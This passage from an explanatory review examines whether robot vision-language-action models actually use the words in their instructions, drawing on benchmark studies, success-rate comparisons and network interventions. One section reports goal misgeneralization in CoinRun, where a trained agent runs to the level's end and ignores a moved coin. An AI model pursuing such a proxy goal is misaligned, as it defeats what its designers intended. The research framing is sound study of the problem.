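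Liu and colleagues classify new objects, containers and wordings as tests of "semantics", and the RL version did noticeably better than the copying version on these tests overall. But they suggest that it did better with new objects because it had learned a way of grasping that depended less on the type of object. In one test, the copying version kept trying to grasp an object that it was already holding. It had found the right object, so we can't judge from this failure whether it understood the object's name. The RL version's largest gains were in tests of execution, such as those in which someone moved the object during the task. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that this kind of RL requires far more resources than copying.

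The tests of π∗0.6 are even less informative about understanding. Each specialised version did one kind of task, so it could improve at folding shirts without getting better at distinguishing an instruction to fold shirts from other instructions. π0.7 followed instructions better than its predecessors in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had never seen. It could also respond to unusual descriptions, such as a request for the object someone would use to eat soup. But it differed from earlier models in many ways besides learning from practice. It handled unusual descriptions better when a separate image model, trained largely on web data, supplied a picture of the intended result. This suggests that pretraining is an important source of its understanding.

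Better descriptions of recorded movements can also help robots follow words, without any trial and error. *FineVLA* (2026) trained a model on instructions that specified how to do a task as well as what to achieve. On real two-armed robots, the best mixture of detailed and ordinary instructions scored 62.7 out of 100, compared with 49.9 for ordinary instructions alone. The detail helped most with the robot's pose, the colour of the object and the direction of approach, where compliance improved by 18 to 23 points.

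Once a robot understands enough instructions, people can use them to teach it something new. Ai and colleagues had no robot recordings of loading an air fryer, but a person could talk π0.7 through the task with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". They then trained a higher-level policy on these instructions, and the robot could do the task about as well without the person. This is close to grounding transfer, since the new task gets its content from phrases that the robot can already act on. (The model had seen similar appliances in other data, so "air fryer" was not an entirely new term.)

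These studies suggest that practice has mainly improved robots' movements, while their ability to follow new instructions comes more from pretraining and well-described recordings. The distinction is fairly clear for a word like "red", because a robot can reach for the red cup and still drop it. It is less clear for "fold", because directly grounding that word includes knowing how to fold a shirt. When π∗0.6 practised with a strict rule about collars, it learned to leave the collar facing up, which its demonstrations had often failed to teach. Practice changed what the robot did when asked to fold a shirt, but the people judging its attempts decided what counted as folded.

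## Testing whether the agent has learned what a word means

A robot that folds a shirt whenever someone tells it to may have learned the word "fold", or it may fold any shirt in front of it. Its success rate would be the same in both cases. Developers of VLAs usually report success rates on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves groceries, bowls and other objects. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists four models that score between 97% and 98.6%. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that LIBERO's test tasks use the same instructions and objects as its training tasks, and that the starting positions differ too little for a person to notice.

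### A test in six steps

A more informative test changes one thing at a time. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a red key from a table.

| Step | Example | What a pass would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instruction, keep the scene | Ask for the blue key on the same table | Doing whatever the scene suggests |
| Change the scene, keep the instruction | Swap the two keys | Going to a remembered place |
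| Change the wording | Ask for the "crimson" key, or show the agent a new object, call it a "dax" and ask for the dax | Recognising only the wording used in training |
| Make a new combination | Ask for a red cup after practice with red keys and blue cups | Treating each whole instruction as a label |
| Change the world | Use another room, simulator or robot | Using the word in a way that fits only the training world |
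| Intervene in the network | Put the internal state for "blue" in place of the one for "red", and see whether the agent fetches the blue key | Storing the word's meaning without using it |

Failures are harder to interpret than passes, because a robot may understand "cup" and still be unable to lift one. Testers should therefore record which object the robot reaches for, as well as whether it finishes the task.

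### How much success depends on the instruction

Before changing the instruction, it helps to remove it. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time, and still does so when the instruction is blank. If $S$ is the success rate with instructions and $S_0$ the rate without them, the share of success that depends on language is

$$D = \frac{S - S_0}{S} = \frac{0.95 - 0.95}{0.95} = 0.$$

If the scene allows only one sensible task, the robot's high score is not evidence that it understands its instructions or that it doesn't, because a person could also do that task without them.

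Now suppose the scene allows four tasks, all equally common in the test, and the robot can do each of them 95% of the time. Without an instruction it has to guess, so it succeeds about 24% of the time, and $D$ is 0.75. With $k$ tasks, a robot that understands every instruction and guesses when there is none has a $D$ of $1 - 1/k$. A low $D$ is therefore evidence of poor understanding only if the scene allows more than one task.

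Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured success with and without instructions on LIBERO's four groups of ten tasks. Their figures give these values of $D$.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 31% | 42% | 90% | 23% |
| π0 | 71% | 73% | 96% | 82% |

On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT is almost exactly the robot in the example, with 98.4% success with instructions and 98.2% without. The Goal tasks are different because all ten share one scene. There, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 reach the 90% expected of a robot that has to guess. (Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, had also found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed instructions on the Object tasks. They reported a significant drop only on the Long tasks, which is hard to square with Fang and colleagues' figures.)

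π0 seems to depend on language much more, but a blank instruction is unlike anything in its training and may simply confuse it. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0 succeeded 26% of the time. With an added method for steering its actions, it succeeded 62.5% of the time, although the command still said nothing about the task. Much of π0's apparent dependence on language was probably sensitivity to unusual input.

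Training a second model without instructions avoids this problem. *LangForce* (2026) reports that such a model succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model with instructions. By this measure, only about 7% of the instructed model's success depended on language.

### New instructions in a familiar scene

Fei and colleagues changed the target in LIBERO's instructions, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, but left the scene the same. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. Fang and colleagues found the same with a larger set of new instructions. π0.5 touched the object it was told to pick up in 30.8% of attempts, but completed the task it had originally learned for that scene in 60.9%. For one group of instructions, Fang and colleagues then removed the original task's object, which doubled the average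 success rate across three models from 20% to 40%. The robots therefore partly understood the new instructions, but the familiar object distracted them.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) show which parts of an instruction π0.5 missed. The model succeeded 93.8% of the time on LIBERO's own tasks and 21.4% on 59 new tasks in the same scenes. When they changed which object it had to pick up, it succeeded 29.3% of the time. When they changed where it had to put the object, for instance from the plate to the stove, it failed in all 260 attempts.

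Robot models do use language in some settings. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the ten Goal tasks, which share one scene, and replaced each task's instruction with another task's. The models did the requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of attempts and never did the original one. Training had paired this scene with all ten instructions, so the models had to use the instruction to tell which task to do. But because they had already seen these instructions, a model could pass by treating each sentence as the name of a movement, without knowing what "bowl" or "stove" contributes to the sentence.

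An instruction can also say how to do a task. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts by three general-purpose robot models and had another model write advice for correcting each one. They also made a reversed version of the advice, changing "move left" to "move right", for example. When the robots tried again, they succeeded 12.8% of the time with the correct advice and 11.8% with the reversed advice. They succeeded 28.2% of the time without advice, but this comparison is less clean because those attempts also used a new random seed.

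Park and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the problem, since one sentence usually describes a whole recording. They wrote new instructions for individual stretches of movement and retrained the models. Before retraining, the robots moved in the instructed direction in about 53% of attempts, where chance was 50%. Afterward, they did so in about 84%. Retraining did not consistently help them finish tasks, and they still failed when the task required a particular path or grip.

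### The same instruction in a changed scene

When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90% to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal tasks. In one demonstration, they replaced the salad dressing with a can of soup and told the robot to pick up the dressing, and it picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the robot closed its gripper on nothing. π0's success rate also fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when Fei and colleagues moved the camera, which doesn't change what any word means.

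Moving an object can make a task impossible, so Ide and colleagues kept only new positions where another robot model usually succeeded. With targets 4 to 12 centimetres from their usual places, π0.5 succeeded 89.5% of the time and X-VLA 22.1%, although both score about 98% on the standard test. π0.5 got that result when it took a new image after every ten actions. When it took one after every fifty, as it does by default, its success rate fell to 40.2%, a drop clearly not caused by misunderstanding the word "soup".

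### Why more of the same reward does not help

The best-known example of an agent that learned the wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where it started at the left of each level and got a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. The trained agent avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

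A success rate alone may not show whether an agent has learned what a word means. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way collected a moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect it by accident.

The program that gives the reward is correct, since it pays only for the coin, so this is a different problem from a reward model that approves of the wrong drawer. The trouble is that reaching the coin and reaching the end coincide in every training level. For any sequence of actions $\tau$ that the agent tries there,

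$$R_{\text{coin}}(\tau) = R_{\text{end}}(\tau).$$

The rewards would be the same if the designer had wanted the agent to run to the end. Another million episodes can make the agent better at jumping over enemies, but the agent can't learn from them which goal the designer meant. The agent that learned "red" only from red keys had the same problem.

New levels can separate the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin at random in the last 20% of each training level is enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in a level, even in parts where it has never seen one. *CoinRun* describes another agent that learned to go for the coin after further training in levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no reward there.

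Robots that learn by copying show the same pattern. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on one LIBERO task, using demonstrations that all began with the target in its usual place. Its score on the standard test stayed at 100%, but its success rate with the target elsewhere fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied cameras, lighting and layouts, which raised its success rate after camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%.

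### Synonyms and stray words

Fei and colleagues also rewrote LIBERO's instructions, making them longer or describing objects indirectly. This lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, less than almost any other change they made. A robot could do well on this test either by understanding both versions or by ignoring them. When Zhou and colleagues gave a robot the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd", it picked up the salad dressing much as before. A second test is therefore needed, in which the meaning does change. If the original instruction says "red key", then "crimson key" should lead to the same action and "blue key" to a different one.

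Ide and colleagues also found a fault in the benchmark: LIBERO-Plus had added text such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to 84.7% of its instructions. Removing this text raised the success of two small models, both versions of SmolVLA, by 17.7 to 51.7 points, while eight other models changed by at most 8.2. Adding two harmless words could lower one SmolVLA model's success by 76 points, even though the model did the right task when given a different familiar instruction. Following instructions and tolerating changes in their wording are evidently separate abilities.

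Different tests of wording can also rank models differently. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that the model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus came fourth on LIBERO-Para, a set of paraphrased instructions.

GLAM's agent handled invented names just by matching words, so a tester using such names should also show the object while naming it and leave the name out of any later description.

### New combinations and new worlds

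Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, designed a benchmark in which a robot can't work out its task from the scene. They measured how much each scene leaves open with

$$H = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K} \log_2 K_s,$$

where $K_s$ is the number of tasks that share scene $s$ and $K$ is the total, assuming equally many demonstrations of each task. Their 75 tasks share six kinds of scene, which gives 3.78 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 14 tasks. LIBERO's 0.88 bits are equivalent to a choice between fewer than two.

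π0.5 was scored separately on whether it chose the right object or action and on whether it carried the action out. The scores given here are for choosing correctly.

| Test | Spatial words | Colours, sizes, shapes and actions |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| As in training, blank instruction | 16.0% | 16.6% |
| Objects swapped, same instruction | 45.5% | 77.5% |
| Same layout, new combination of words | 58.0% | 32.4% |
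| New layout and new combination | 44.9% | 34.2% |

The result with the blank instruction shows that π0.5 did use language here. But it often failed when familiar words appeared in a new combination, so it seems to have learned many of the instructions as whole labels. In a test restricted to colours, sizes, shapes and actions, increasing the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task improved all the scores, but the gap between scores on familiar instructions and new combinations stayed at about 55 points.

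The vision-language model Qwen3-VL answered 19 of 20 questions about these objects correctly, but a robot model built on it chose correctly only 31.1% of the time with new combinations. A correct answer to "which block is red?" is therefore weak evidence that a robot will use "red" when it acts.

Guo and colleagues trained on a fairly narrow set of tasks, and they acknowledge that π0.7 reportedly follows instructions better with more diverse data. Hou and Zhao's results suggest that adding diversity is not easy. After extra training, π0.5 reached 90% on one new task, but 28% on five new tasks and 4% on the same five when the training also included LIBERO's 40 original tasks.

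Testing in a new world should come after these tests, because so much changes at once that a failure is hard to explain. Fei and colleagues found that two changes together, such as a new camera position and a noisy image, hurt performance more than expected from their separate effects. A failure in a new world also doesn't show that the word was ungrounded in the old one, since functional grounding is relative to an environment. A pass is more informative, as when SIMA 2 recognised an unfamiliar kind of campfire in ASKA.

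### Intervening in a robot's network

Researchers can often read the instruction from a network's internal states, but the network may not use that information to act. To test whether it does, they have to change those states and see whether the agent acts differently.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the internal states of robot models during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. SmolVLA did so in 52.1% of episodes and GR00T N1.5 in 57.0%. In tests on a physical arm, they also moved the block from the recorded task 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the block's old position every time, and closed its hand on the wrong block or on nothing.

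Grant and colleagues conclude that these states encode a path to fixed coordinates, not an object. This is convincing for the states they replaced, but in the simulated tests those came from late layers of the part of the network that generates movements. Those layers would probably encode a path even if the robot had identified the object correctly at an earlier stage. To test whether the robot has learned what "red" means, researchers would have to change only the earlier states that encode the colour and let the robot find its own way to the key.

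In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) gave π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 altered instructions, then restored the original internal states one layer at a time to see which layers brought the predicted movement back towards the demonstrated one. Both models reacted strongly to blank instructions and reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". They reacted much less to synonyms, as one would hope, but also, less encouragingly, to the names of objects that weren't in the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi note that the method shows where language influences an action, not whether the model interprets it correctly.

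### How a network connects a scene to a word

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used interventions to study how the connection between a word and its surroundings forms during training. They trained small language models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes about what is happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother.

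An ordinary language model would use the same token for "book" in the note and in the conversation, which would make the connection trivial to learn. So Wu and colleagues gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of the surroundings and one for speech. The two tokens for "book" were initially as different as those for "book" and "horse", and the model had to learn that they belong together solely by being trained to predict the next token.

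In the test, a note might say that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the model's surprisal at the spoken word "book", which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that word. They then replaced the book in the note with something else, such as a toy. The difference is the grounding information gain:

$$G = -\log P(\text{book} \mid \text{toy in the note}) + \log P(\text{book} \mid \text{book in the note}).$$

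If the probability of "book" is 0.02 after the toy and 0.10 after the book, the gain is $\log 5$, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. Wu and colleagues averaged this gain over 100 nouns, using ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as replacements.

The gain grew during training in Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design. Early in training, the gain tended to be largest for nouns whose two tokens often appeared close together in the transcripts. Later this relationship weakened while the gain kept rising, so how often the two tokens appear together doesn't fully explain the gain.

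LSTMs, an older kind of network, showed almost no gain. Wu and colleagues say this is probably because an LSTM compresses what it has read into a running summary and can't look up an earlier token directly. But Mamba-2 also carries a fixed-size summary, so compression alone can't explain the result. Wu and colleagues tested only four-layer LSTMs.

In a Transformer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. In the 12-layer model, Wu and colleagues identified "aggregate heads", mostly in layers 7 and 8, which draw heavily on the token in the note when the model is about to predict the spoken word. Late in training, setting these heads' outputs to zero raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76. Switching off "gather heads", which collect information at the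 token in the note in earlier layers, caused no such rise. This is good evidence that the model uses the aggregate heads to get from the note to the word.

The notes are still text, so by Harnad's standard this model has connected symbols with other symbols. Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be seen as a study of "symbol binding", and they therefore repeated it with conversations about photographs. A vision network trained without any text turned each photograph into vectors, and for the mismatched cases another model painted over the relevant object. The gain was smaller but followed the same course. Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. Wu and colleagues also found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5, a full-sized vision-language model, but this was a case study without systematic interventions.

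The version with photographs comes fairly close to what Harnad calls identification, since the model names a thing from its appearance. But the model never acts on the thing or finds out that it was wrong about it, so the study doesn't address functional grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to merely pairing words with images applies here. An agent also has to be able to find the right object on the table when given the word "key".

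The same intervention would be more revealing in an agent that acts. Researchers could look for attention heads that connect "red" in the instruction with the red key in the camera image, and switch them off. If the robot then chose between the red and blue keys at random but still picked them up as skilfully as before, those heads would be part of how it uses the word. If it still chose the red key, it must be finding the key another way, perhaps by its place on the table.
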